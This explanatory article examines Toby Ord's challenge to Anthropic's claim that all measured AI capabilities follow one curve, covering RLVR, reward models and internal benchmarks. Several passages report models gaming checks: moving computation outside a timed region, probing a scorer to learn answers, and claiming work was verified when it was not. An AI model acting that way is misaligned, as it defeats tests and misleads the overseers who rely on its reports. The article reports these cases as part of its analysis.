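# Toby Ord's dispute with Anthropic over whether all AI capabilities improve on the same curve

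## What Anthropic and Toby Ord said in June 2026

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that every AI ability it could measure had so far followed the same curve. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected that month that the company had not supported this claim. He suspected that AI improves most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and that other abilities will level off at a lower point.

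Whether all AI capabilities improve on the same curve affects how much of their own work AI companies can hand to AI. Some of that work can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Other work can't, such as deciding which research idea should get a month of computing time. If AI gets steadily better at these decisions too, people may end up with little to do in developing the next generation of models. Otherwise, they will keep setting the direction and, to some extent, the pace of development.

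### The sentence and its place in the essay

The disputed sentence comes from *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. According to *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, which covers a talk he gave two weeks earlier, Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, its Head of Public Benefit and the leader of the Anthropic Institute. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, which Favaro and Clark define as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Most of the essay presents evidence, from public benchmarks and from inside the company, that Claude already speeds up Anthropic's work.

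Favaro and Clark write that Claude can often find the method when given a goal, and can match or beat a skilled person at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They see large gaps remaining when Claude has to choose the goal. People still have better taste and judgement, they write, in picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and seeing when an approach is a dead end. They also concede that nobody knows whether today's training methods could produce this research judgement.

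The essay then describes three possible futures, and the disputed sentence belongs to the first, in which the trend stalls. This could happen for several reasons. The essay's exponential curves might turn out to be S-curves, which climb steeply and then flatten. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data. Energy or chips might run short, or a sudden shock might cut the supply of either. Anthropic says it includes this scenario for completeness and does not think it likely. It writes that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including capabilities that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. It adds that it has not yet seen the curve bend.

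At that point in the essay, these two sentences are the whole argument against a stall, and they can answer only some of the worries. A record of rising capabilities is evidence about whether judgement will come with further training, but not about whether there will be enough electricity.

The two remaining futures depend on the sentence to different degrees. In one, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading there. This prediction could hold even if the sentence were wrong, because Anthropic argues separately that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, since each researcher would be directing far more work than before. The last future, full recursive self-improvement, depends heavily on the sentence. AI would have to acquire the abilities that people still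 supply, and the main reason to expect this is that AI has already acquired others, including some soft ones.

### Ord's two posts

Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the author of *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. He responded on 9 June with two short social media posts, which the news aggregator Digg reproduced. The essay already had critics, but most had other complaints. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, from 5 June, quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology on the "hype train" that the big AI companies were boarding. It also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before. Ord challenged one sentence in the essay and the evidence for it, and did not discuss Anthropic's motives.

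Four claims can be separated in the posts, and Ord did not put them forward with equal confidence:

1. Anthropic's sentence is crucial to its argument, and the company has not supported it.
2. AI has improved impressively on tasks with an automatic check, thanks to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method that relies on such checks.
3. Some of this improvement carries over to tasks without a check, "but notably less".
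4. Those tasks follow a curve of their own, "with a lower plateau". Ord offered this as a guess.

Readers can check the charge that the sentence lacks support by reading the essay. Favaro and Clark give figures for both of the squishier capabilities they name, but all of the figures come from software work at Anthropic. The charge is too harsh if the sentence covers only what the company has measured internally, but fair if it covers capabilities in general, as the argument against a stall requires.

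Few people would dispute the claim about verifiable tasks. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded three weeks after the posts, Ord gave the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Models solved a couple of per cent of its problems in late 2024 and nearly all of them by the end of 2025.

Ord grants that there is some transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. His claim about transfer is a comparison, and he didn't put a number on it. To rebut it, a critic would have to find nearly as much improvement on tasks without a check as on tasks with one.

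Ord's guess about a plateau, the level at which performance stops rising under a given way of training, is the boldest of the four and the hardest to test. He did not say how high the plateau would be, when models would reach it or which tasks would show it first. His guess and Anthropic's statement could both be true, because Anthropic was describing its curves so far, and two abilities can rise together for years before one levels off.

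Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, agreed with Ord. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have answered the posts in public. The company had earlier not replied when Scientific American asked about a similar charge, that it had overstated what its systems can do.

Anthropic and Ord are closer to each other than the headline version of their dispute suggests. Anthropic wrote about past progress in what it can measure, and did not say that all capabilities "scale uniformly". In the same passage it allowed that the curves might flatten, and it named judgement as the ability that might not arrive, which is close to what Ord guessed. Ord accepted that some improvement does transfer, and did not say that training on mathematics and code teaches a model nothing else. He also takes the prospect of AI improving itself seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that an explosive rise in capabilities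 was unlikely, but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI.

Anthropic and Ord therefore still disagree, but more narrowly than the headline suggests. Anthropic treats the abilities it has measured as a reasonable guide to the ones it has not. Ord thinks the way developers train these models is a reason to distrust that guide.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the checker

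Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, explains the calculation. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the passages people wrote become more probable.

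Pretraining doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text is good. The model learns to predict the next word, and the text itself supplies the correct answer, whether it is a sonnet or a proof. Any capabilities a model gains at this stage therefore don't depend on the kind of checker Ord had in mind.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards, often following a round of imitation in which the model copies good answers written by people. In RL the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that earned more. The aim is to maximise the average of r(x, y), where x is the question, y the model's answer and r the reward, which can come from any source. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches models to solve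 science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A program can often mark the code, but it cannot mark helpfulness in the same way.

RLVR is RL in which the reward comes from an automatic check of the result, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

Suppose the question is 47 × 36. The correct answer, 1,692, is stored in a file that the model is never shown. The model writes out eight attempts with working, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Two end in 1,692. The other six contain mistakes; one leaves out a carried digit and ends in 1,592. A short program then compares each final number with the stored answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

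The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25. The next step depends on the algorithm. One that Liu and colleagues single out is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the two correct attempts somewhat more probable and those in the six wrong attempts somewhat less probable. The model is then slightly more likely to use the approach that worked when given a similar sum. Training repeats this cycle over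 many problems.

This procedure is cheap because no person reads the attempts, and a developer can run it on as many problems as it has answer keys and computers for. But it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average, every score would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Liu and colleagues describe this shortage of successes as one of the method's main difficulties.

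The checker tests only the final number, but the update applies to the whole attempt. If both successful attempts happened to double-check each line, the model becomes more likely to double-check, a habit that could be useful well beyond arithmetic. Transfer might come about partly in this way. A drawback of checking only the final number is that an attempt that made two mistakes and reached 1,692 by luck would have earned the same reward.

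If the request were for a letter of condolence instead of a sum, the short program would have no file with the right answer to compare against. Liu and colleagues point out that RLVR works only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there it tends to capture a narrow idea of quality that leaves out tone, style and general helpfulness.

As a substitute, developers repeatedly ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model can then score any letter, but its scores are only estimates of what people like. A model trained against it for long enough may find answers that score well but that people dislike, typically because they are repetitive or far too long. A checker that compares two numbers is much less prone to this problem.

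So RL continues on tasks that checkers can't verify, but with a reward that is noisier and easier to fool. Ord's guess holds only if this worse reward limits performance and whatever transfers from the verifiable tasks is too little to make up for it.

### Open-ended is not the same as uncheckable

Ord distinguished between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. A program can mark the result of a verifiable task right or wrong quickly and with few resources. Non-verifiable tasks have no such check, either because their quality is a matter of judgement or because it becomes clear only much later.

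Anthropic's sentence used another word, "open-ended", which Favaro and Clark apply to problems without a clear specification, where the engineer is not sure what the answer will look like. An open-ended task leaves the worker to find the method or the goal. Its result may or may not be something anyone can check, and the same is true of a clearly specified task. Three of the four examples below are adapted from Anthropic.

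| | A program can check the result | No program can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal and method are clear** | Repair an export button that has stopped working | Make a letter sound warmer |
| **Goal or method is left open** | Find out why thousands of training jobs are crashing | Decide what the team should build next quarter |

The crashing jobs were a real case that the essay uses to illustrate its most open-ended tier. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. Nobody could have written down the steps in advance, but the result was very easy to check because Claude could switch the crash on and off. A model can improve very quickly at this sort of work, and that doesn't count against Ord's argument. We can't infer much about non-verifiable tasks from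 a rising score on "open-ended tasks" until we know how many of those tasks were like the crash.

Ord's later remarks mix the two distinctions a little. Explaining to 80,000 Hours why research is harder to automate than programming, he said that a programmer knows what they want and types it in, while in AI research "you don't know what you want". That may well be right, but it is a point about specification, and evidence for it does not automatically support the separate point about rewards.

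A task can be hard to check because it is poorly specified, but also because its result takes a long time to arrive. Ord's example is running a café. Any accountant can establish whether a café makes money, but only after months of real trading. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, paraphrases Ord as saying that an AI learning to run a café the way models learned mathematics would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. In the interview itself, Ord said that some skills lack verifiable rewards only "in an artificial environment". Better simulations or a large amount of recorded experience could help with such tasks.

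Other tasks can be judged at once, but the judgment is a matter of taste, such as whether a joke is funny or whether code is pleasant for the next engineer to work with. Two competent people may disagree without either being mistaken. Waiting longer or building better simulations doesn't help, because there is no hidden fact to uncover. Developers can collect opinions, but the reward can be no better than those opinions.

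Some tasks can never be checked. Suppose a team spends a quarter on one project and drops another. It cannot be certain that it chose well, because it will never know how the dropped project would have gone with the same people and time. Much of what Favaro and Clark call research taste consists of choices like this. A researcher who gives up on an approach usually does not find out whether another two weeks would have made it work.

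## Anthropic's case that measured capabilities have followed one curve

Anthropic bases its claim on several abilities it has measured, some that a program can score and some that depend on opinion. All of them have risen within about a year. Anthropic argues that if the abilities that depend on opinion were going to fall behind, they should have begun to do so by now.

Some of Anthropic's evidence is public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic cites a rise from about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024 to 12 hours for one released two years later. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can confirm a published paper's results by rerunning its code, scores rose from roughly 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. These figures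 don't help much against Ord, because they come mostly from tasks that a program can grade, and he expects fast progress on those. Anthropic's case therefore depends on its internal measurements.

| Measure | Result | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code run faster | About 3× in May 2025, about 52× in April 2026 | A clock and a set of correctness tests |
| Weak-to-strong research project | 23% of a performance gap closed by two people, 97% by Claude | A program that holds the right answers |
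| Success on the most open-ended tasks | 26% in November 2025, 76% in May 2026 | A Claude model that reads the session |
| Code quality | Worse than human code in late 2025, about equal by mid-2026 | The opinions of staff |
| Choosing the next research step | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | A Claude model that knows how the session ended |

These results are harder to dismiss together than individually. The measures have different designs and judges, so a flaw in one would not explain the gains in the others. Several cover work that a sceptic would have expected AI to struggle with, such as solving problems without a specification or choosing what to try next. Whatever "the same curve" means, Anthropic can point out that it knows of no measured ability that failed to improve while the others did.

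The five measures differ a great deal, however, in how close they come to the tasks Ord had in mind.

### Making code run faster

When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the original correctness tests. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model when the essay appeared, made it about 52 times as fast on average.

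The speedup task is verifiable from start to finish, so Ord would expect a steep rise, and the data do form a curve. On 9 June, the day Ord posted, Anthropic published a system card, its standard report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic disclosed a bug in the speedup test. Earlier runs had used different processors, which affected the timings. Anthropic reran the test on identical hardware, about 30 times per model. The best result so far rose from 4× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 6.6×, 16×, 31×, 36× and then 61× for Mythos Preview. The correction raised most of the scores but did not change the overall pattern.

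From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, the speedup doubled roughly every three months. Mythos 5 reached 70× two months later, short of the roughly 100× that the earlier pace would have produced. One smaller gain does not establish a bend in the curve, and there is a limit to how fast any piece of code can run. The score also depends on persistence. Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 33×, compared with its predecessor's 51×, because it typically made one more round of improvements, judged the result good enough, and stopped.

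Even timed tests can be gamed. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos Preview that the model had sometimes moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, leaving almost nothing to time. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the score.

### The weak-to-strong project

Favaro and Clark describe another result as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. Claude studied how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

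Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is its score after training with the method under test. If w were 60, c were 80 and s were 75, the method would have recovered 15 of the 20 points between w and c, or 0.75 of the gap.

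In the main experiment, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings and recovered 0.97 of the gap.

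The problem was open-ended, since each agent got only a vague starting direction and no instructions about which methods to try. But the results could be verified. Although preferences between chatbot answers are a matter of taste, people had already stated theirs, and the scoring program checked the agents' predictions against them. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single, objective measure of success.

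The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their next best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not adapted the method well, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and learning the right answer from whether the score went up. The team caught and disqualified such entries.

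Later work has weakened the objection that such methods don't carry over. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the agents still had benchmarks to aim at, and they mostly refined published techniques. On flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same technique.

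The follow-up makes Claude's skill at this kind of research look more robust, but neither project shows a curve of improvement across generations of Claude. The figures of 97% and 23% compare one model with two people. A chart of the agents' progress over 800 hours climbs, but it tracks only one project. To find a trend, Anthropic would have to give the same problem to older and newer models.

### Success on open-ended tasks

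Anthropic measures session success, one of the two squishier capabilities it names, on its engineers' daily work rather than on set problems. A Claude model reads the record of a session in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It counts the session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic sorts the sessions into four tiers, from trivial to open-ended, and charts the success rate in each for six successive models. The rate in the open-ended tier rose by 50 percentage points in six months.

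That series is real, and the gain is very large. But the essay's example from the top tier, the crashing training jobs, was easy to check. The essay doesn't break down the rest of the tier, but if most of it resembles that case, the rise to 76% is among the successes that Ord already grants.

Scoring single sessions also leaves out some of the most important cases. A judge that reads one session can see whether a crash stopped, but not whether a project that looked sensible in May had proved a waste of time by August. It can therefore hardly count as failures any decisions whose quality shows only much later, however often Claude gets them wrong.

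Some of the rise may also have come from changes in how engineers used Claude. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. Engineers may have learned which problems to give it, or may have stopped checking its answers so closely, and so would correct it less often. A judge from the same family of models might also miss the same errors as Claude. When Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, it found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. In one of these, Claude told a user that a revised reporting tool had been "verified end-to-end", but the tool failed as soon as the user ran it. If nobody had run it, a judge might have recorded a success. Still, such errors are much too rare to account for a 50-point rise.

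Anthropic has since built a test, CoBench, that removes part of this doubt. It gives a model the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment in the company's history and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Because the problems are open-ended but have known answers, CoBench is a better measure of work like investigating the crash, though it can't measure work that has no answer.

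The early results are less smooth than the essay's chart. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model beat Mythos 5 but scored slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 had done somewhat worse than the older Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the test. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 scored lower because it ran shorter investigations, and its staff found Mythos 5.1 a little more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic also estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

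### Code quality

Code quality is the other squishier capability in the disputed sentence. Anthropic says good code has to work, and another engineer has to be able to understand it and build on it. Tests can often show whether code works, but whether it is readable and easy to extend is partly a matter of taste, and this is the essay's clearest example of an ability that no program can grade.

It also has the least data. Favaro and Clark report that staff do not fully agree, but that many believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good. They expect it to be better within a year. Two impressions and a forecast are not enough to draw a curve. The essay does not mention any blind comparison, in which engineers would rate code without knowing who wrote it. People who read Claude's code all day may also have grown used to its style.

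Staff opinion is still relevant evidence, since staff have to work with the code. A move from "worse" to "about equal" with engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world would be evidence against the view that uncheckable qualities level off far below human standards. But Ord does expect some transfer, and it should be strongest for code quality, because a model that has practised for a long time on programs with tests has had plenty of opportunity to learn what well-organised code looks like. Progress in readable code is weaker evidence about skills less related to anything a program can check, such as choosing a research programme.

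A firmer related figure comes from code review. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and it calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. However, this is a single measurement of a task whose results can be checked, so it doesn't show whether skills that are harder to check improve at the same rate.

The essay's most quoted figures measure output. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. These figures measure how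 much people use Claude and how much more they produce with it, but not whether its judgement is improving as fast as its programming.

### Choosing the next step

The essay's most relevant experiment examined the small decisions that make up an investigation. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate questions such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models, given only the work up to that point, proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, then judged whether the AI's next step or the researcher's was better.

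The best model of November 2025, Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This test is closer to a non-verifiable task than the speedup test is. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to estimate where it would have led. Hindsight makes that easier. If a session eventually traced the problem to a damaged file, the judge can favour a suggestion to inspect the files. But the method works only where an investigation eventually found something. It also doesn't test the choice of what to investigate, because the models were deciding only what to try next, not whether the problem was worth the time.

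The two percentages cannot show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human's choice only as a fixed baseline. It reports in a footnote that on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

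A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose researchers go astray at a fraction p of their decisions and make strong moves at the rest, and that Mythos Preview's suggestion is better than theirs 64% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second. Its suggestion would then be better in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of cases. That exceeds one half only if p is above about 0.68, so researchers would have to go astray at more than two-thirds of their decisions. Good researchers presumably do better than that, though real decisions don't fall neatly into these two groups and the 20% is a rounded figure for several models.

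Anthropic ran the second set to test whether the judge was biased towards AI. The judge preferred Claude's suggestions only one time in five, which is reassuring because a judge that simply favoured them would be unlikely to choose them so rarely.

The improvement between models is the better argument for Anthropic. All the models faced the same 129 moments, so the choice of moments alone does not explain why Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.5. The gain was 13 points, or about 17 moments. If the moments are independent, that difference has a standard error of around six points, so some improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. Opus 4.5's score may also be distorted, because researchers were working with Claude when they took these detours, and any model that had helped to cause one might well suggest it again.

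Anthropic charted nine models on the detours, which gives a rough series, but it published only one overall figure for the strong moves. Answering Ord's question requires a series for the strong moves, because that would show whether Claude is catching up with people where their judgement is good.

### Research judgement as one more skill

Favaro and Clark call the next-step result an early signal and admit that the evidence is narrow. They use the result to suggest, more broadly, that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a time and then acquire. They say models followed this path with other qualitative skills: explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes (theory of mind), and solving linguistic riddles.

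The suggestion is somewhat persuasive. People have often named an ability that seemed to require real understanding, and models have acquired it a few years later. Language models could explain jokes before RLVR became a standard part of their training, and nobody had to write a program that recognises a good explanation, so they must have learned much of this skill from human writing. If taste is also implicit in what people write, such as reviews, lab notes and arguments about failed experiments, models might learn it even without automatic checks.

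But it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has these three skills, even though they feel soft, and harder to tell whether it has research taste. Riddles have answers, and so do typical theory-of-mind questions, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. A joke usually has a point that an explanation either captures or misses. A team that chooses between two research programmes, however, will usually see the outcome of only one. The list also includes only skills that models did acquire, so we can't use it to estimate how often a missing skill stays missing.

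Another difficulty is that models may have learned these earlier skills, such as explaining jokes, from pretraining. That would be evidence that pretraining is powerful, but it would not show whether more practice at checkable problems would improve a model's taste.

Wen and colleagues offer Anthropic another possible answer by suggesting that taste may matter less than people think. Instead of relying on taste to pick the promising idea out of a hundred, an AI system that can run experiments cheaply could try them all. The agents in the weak-to-strong project succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which suggests that human taste had been ruling out good ideas. But trying everything works only if the successful attempts can be identified, which a program did within moments in that project. Anthropic acknowledges that the main bottleneck could move from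 having ideas to evaluating them. Much of the original problem therefore remains for research that has no good measure of success.

Other evidence from inside the company suggests that judgement was still behind in mid-2026. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview, and the weaknesses they reported included taste, verification and managing a vague task for a week. In the model's first weeks of use, staff also claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The Mythos 5 system card, published five days after the essay, says that AI was speeding up the company's work, but that the acceleration was concentrated in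 engineering execution "rather than research judgment".

None of this contradicts the essay, in which Favaro and Clark concede that the gap exists and that today's training methods may not be able to close it. If they can't, Favaro and Clark write, further progress on judgement might need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Their wider forecast of compounding progress doesn't depend on whether current methods can close the gap, but their suggestion that taste is one more skill does. They support that suggestion with one small experiment and an analogy.

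### Amodei's argument from GPT-2

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already given a reason to expect training on checkable tasks to generalise. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on what developers were achieving with so much reinforcement learning. Companies were building practice environments to teach models how to use Slack or a spreadsheet, and Patel asked why models would need separate training for each piece of software if they could generalise.

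Amodei answered with the history of pretraining. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow body of text, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and getting better at predicting that text did not make it much better at predicting other kinds. Generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which learned from a broad collection of web pages. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, although it had never seen that exact exercise. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. It began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is spreading to many other tasks. On this view, the purpose of the Slack lesson is to add variety, and a model that has practised enough different tasks will cope with new ones.

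Amodei added that performance in reinforcement learning rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same amount. He said Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of tasks, not only in mathematics contests. Patel had noted that no such scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known, and Amodei gave no figures.

The analogy with GPT-2 makes it plausible that a model trained on a hundred kinds of checkable task will do well on the next kind. It is weaker for tasks that can't be checked, which are the ones Ord has doubts about. OpenAI could broaden GPT-2's training data with almost any sort of text, but developers can add only checkable tasks to RLVR.

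Amodei could reply that reinforcement learning includes more than RLVR. He told Patel that the rewards could also be subjective, such as people's preferences, so the training mixture can include non-verifiable tasks. How well that mixture works is an empirical question.

He also made a direct claim about transfer, saying, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He can see results that outsiders can't, but he also runs a company that benefits if people believe the claim, and he did not describe the tests behind it. The claim is also compatible with Ord's, since transfer can be substantial and still bring notably less improvement than direct training.

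In the same conversation, Amodei said his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", even over long periods, was about tasks that are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as a war over Taiwan and linked the rest to tasks that are hard to verify.

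Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that he was almost sure because he was already seeing such transfer. He then described how he might be wrong: AI would master all the verifiable tasks, and many of those skills would generalise, but "we don't fully color in the other side of the box".

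That is very nearly Ord's lower plateau, though Amodei gives it a chance of only about one in twenty over ten years.

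## Ord's case that non-verifiable tasks improve less and level off lower

In his two posts, Ord gives little argument for his guess that non-verifiable tasks will level off lower. A good part of the argument comes from the essays he wrote over much of the previous year about how AI companies turn computing power into better models.

### Five steps to a lower plateau

The full case needs five steps, and Ord has not stated all of them.

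| Step | Has Ord said it? |
|---|---|
| Much of AI's recent progress came from RLVR | Yes, in June, about verifiable tasks |
| RLVR rewards only what an automatic check can detect | Yes, in effect, in February 2026 |
| The resulting skills carry over only partly to tasks without a check | Yes, in June, and he had given reasons in 2025 |
| Whatever else improves those tasks works more slowly | Partly; he thinks pretraining is running out of steam |
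| It also gives out at a lower level | No, though a remark of his about human text points that way |

Ord made an argument similar to that of his June posts nearly four months before the Anthropic essay appeared. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he answered questions about his essays. He wrote that RL training is limited to abilities that have verifiable rewards and that the AI industry cares about enough to train heavily, so benchmark scores had become a worse guide to abilities that nobody was benchmarking. On this account, an ability might improve less because it lacks verifiable rewards or because companies don't care enough to train it. For example, a model may be poor at scoring a cricket match, even though the result can be checked, because no company has trained it to do so.

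If the first three steps are right, AI has probably improved less so far on tasks whose results can't be verified. That doesn't establish that progress on them will level off lower, because slow progress can continue for a long time and eventually reach the same level. It would level off lower only if the other sources of improvement ran out early.

A supporter of Ord can make a fair case that non-verifiable tasks will improve less and level off lower, because the main alternatives to RLVR (more pretraining, reward models and longer thinking) all have limits. Ord himself makes the point about pretraining. He told 80,000 Hours in July that developers had already gone through all the published scientific papers and all the books written up to 2025, so another year's books would not add much. A supporter has to add the other two points. Reward models are noisy and easy to fool, and longer thinking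 helps most when a model can tell that its latest attempt is better than the one before, which is difficult with a letter of condolence.

The best reason to expect non-verifiable tasks to level off lower, and not just improve more slowly, comes from Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord writes that models trained on human text can approach human ability more easily than they can exceed it, because near the top they can no longer copy our best techniques. He compares them to a country that grows fast while catching up with richer ones and then slows down. RL doesn't have this limit, since a program can mark an answer correct even if no person could have found it. Models could then surpass the best humans on verifiable tasks, while their progress on non-verifiable tasks would slow as they approached that level.

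This version of the argument puts the plateau rather high. If a model's research judgement levelled off near that of the best researchers, AI companies could still let it make most of their decisions, which would be consistent with Anthropic's forecast. People would keep setting the direction only if the plateau were well below the top of the human range. One possible reason to expect a lower plateau is that researchers publish their results but seldom write down the choices that led to them, so models have fewer examples of good judgement to learn from than of good science. Ord has not given this reason, and models may still learn some of this judgement from what researchers do write.

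### How much a model can learn from one mark

Ord's doubts about transfer start from the number of bits of information a model receives in each kind of training. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then sees the real one. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, and identifying one token among that many takes about 16 bits (2^16 is 65,536). The model rarely learns that much from a token, because some tokens are far more common than others and the preceding text makes the next one much easier to predict. Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

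In RLVR the model writes out a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed. If it passes a share p of the time, the average information in the mark is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is highest when the model passes half the time, and even then it is only 1 bit.

The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME mathematics competition. If a model solves a quarter of such problems, then p = 0.25 and the formula gives 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits for the whole attempt. Pretraining on 12,000 tokens would instead give the model about 12,000 × 3 = 36,000 bits, or some 44,000 times as much.

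Longer tasks make the ratio worse. When METR tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, it allowed about 16 million tokens per task, and Ord guesses that about a million of these were the model's own output. A pass-or-fail mark on such an attempt would carry at most 1 bit, compared with 3 million bits from the same amount of text. Making a model reliable also takes a lot of training. A model that already passes 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits from another attempt, because the result is rarely a surprise.

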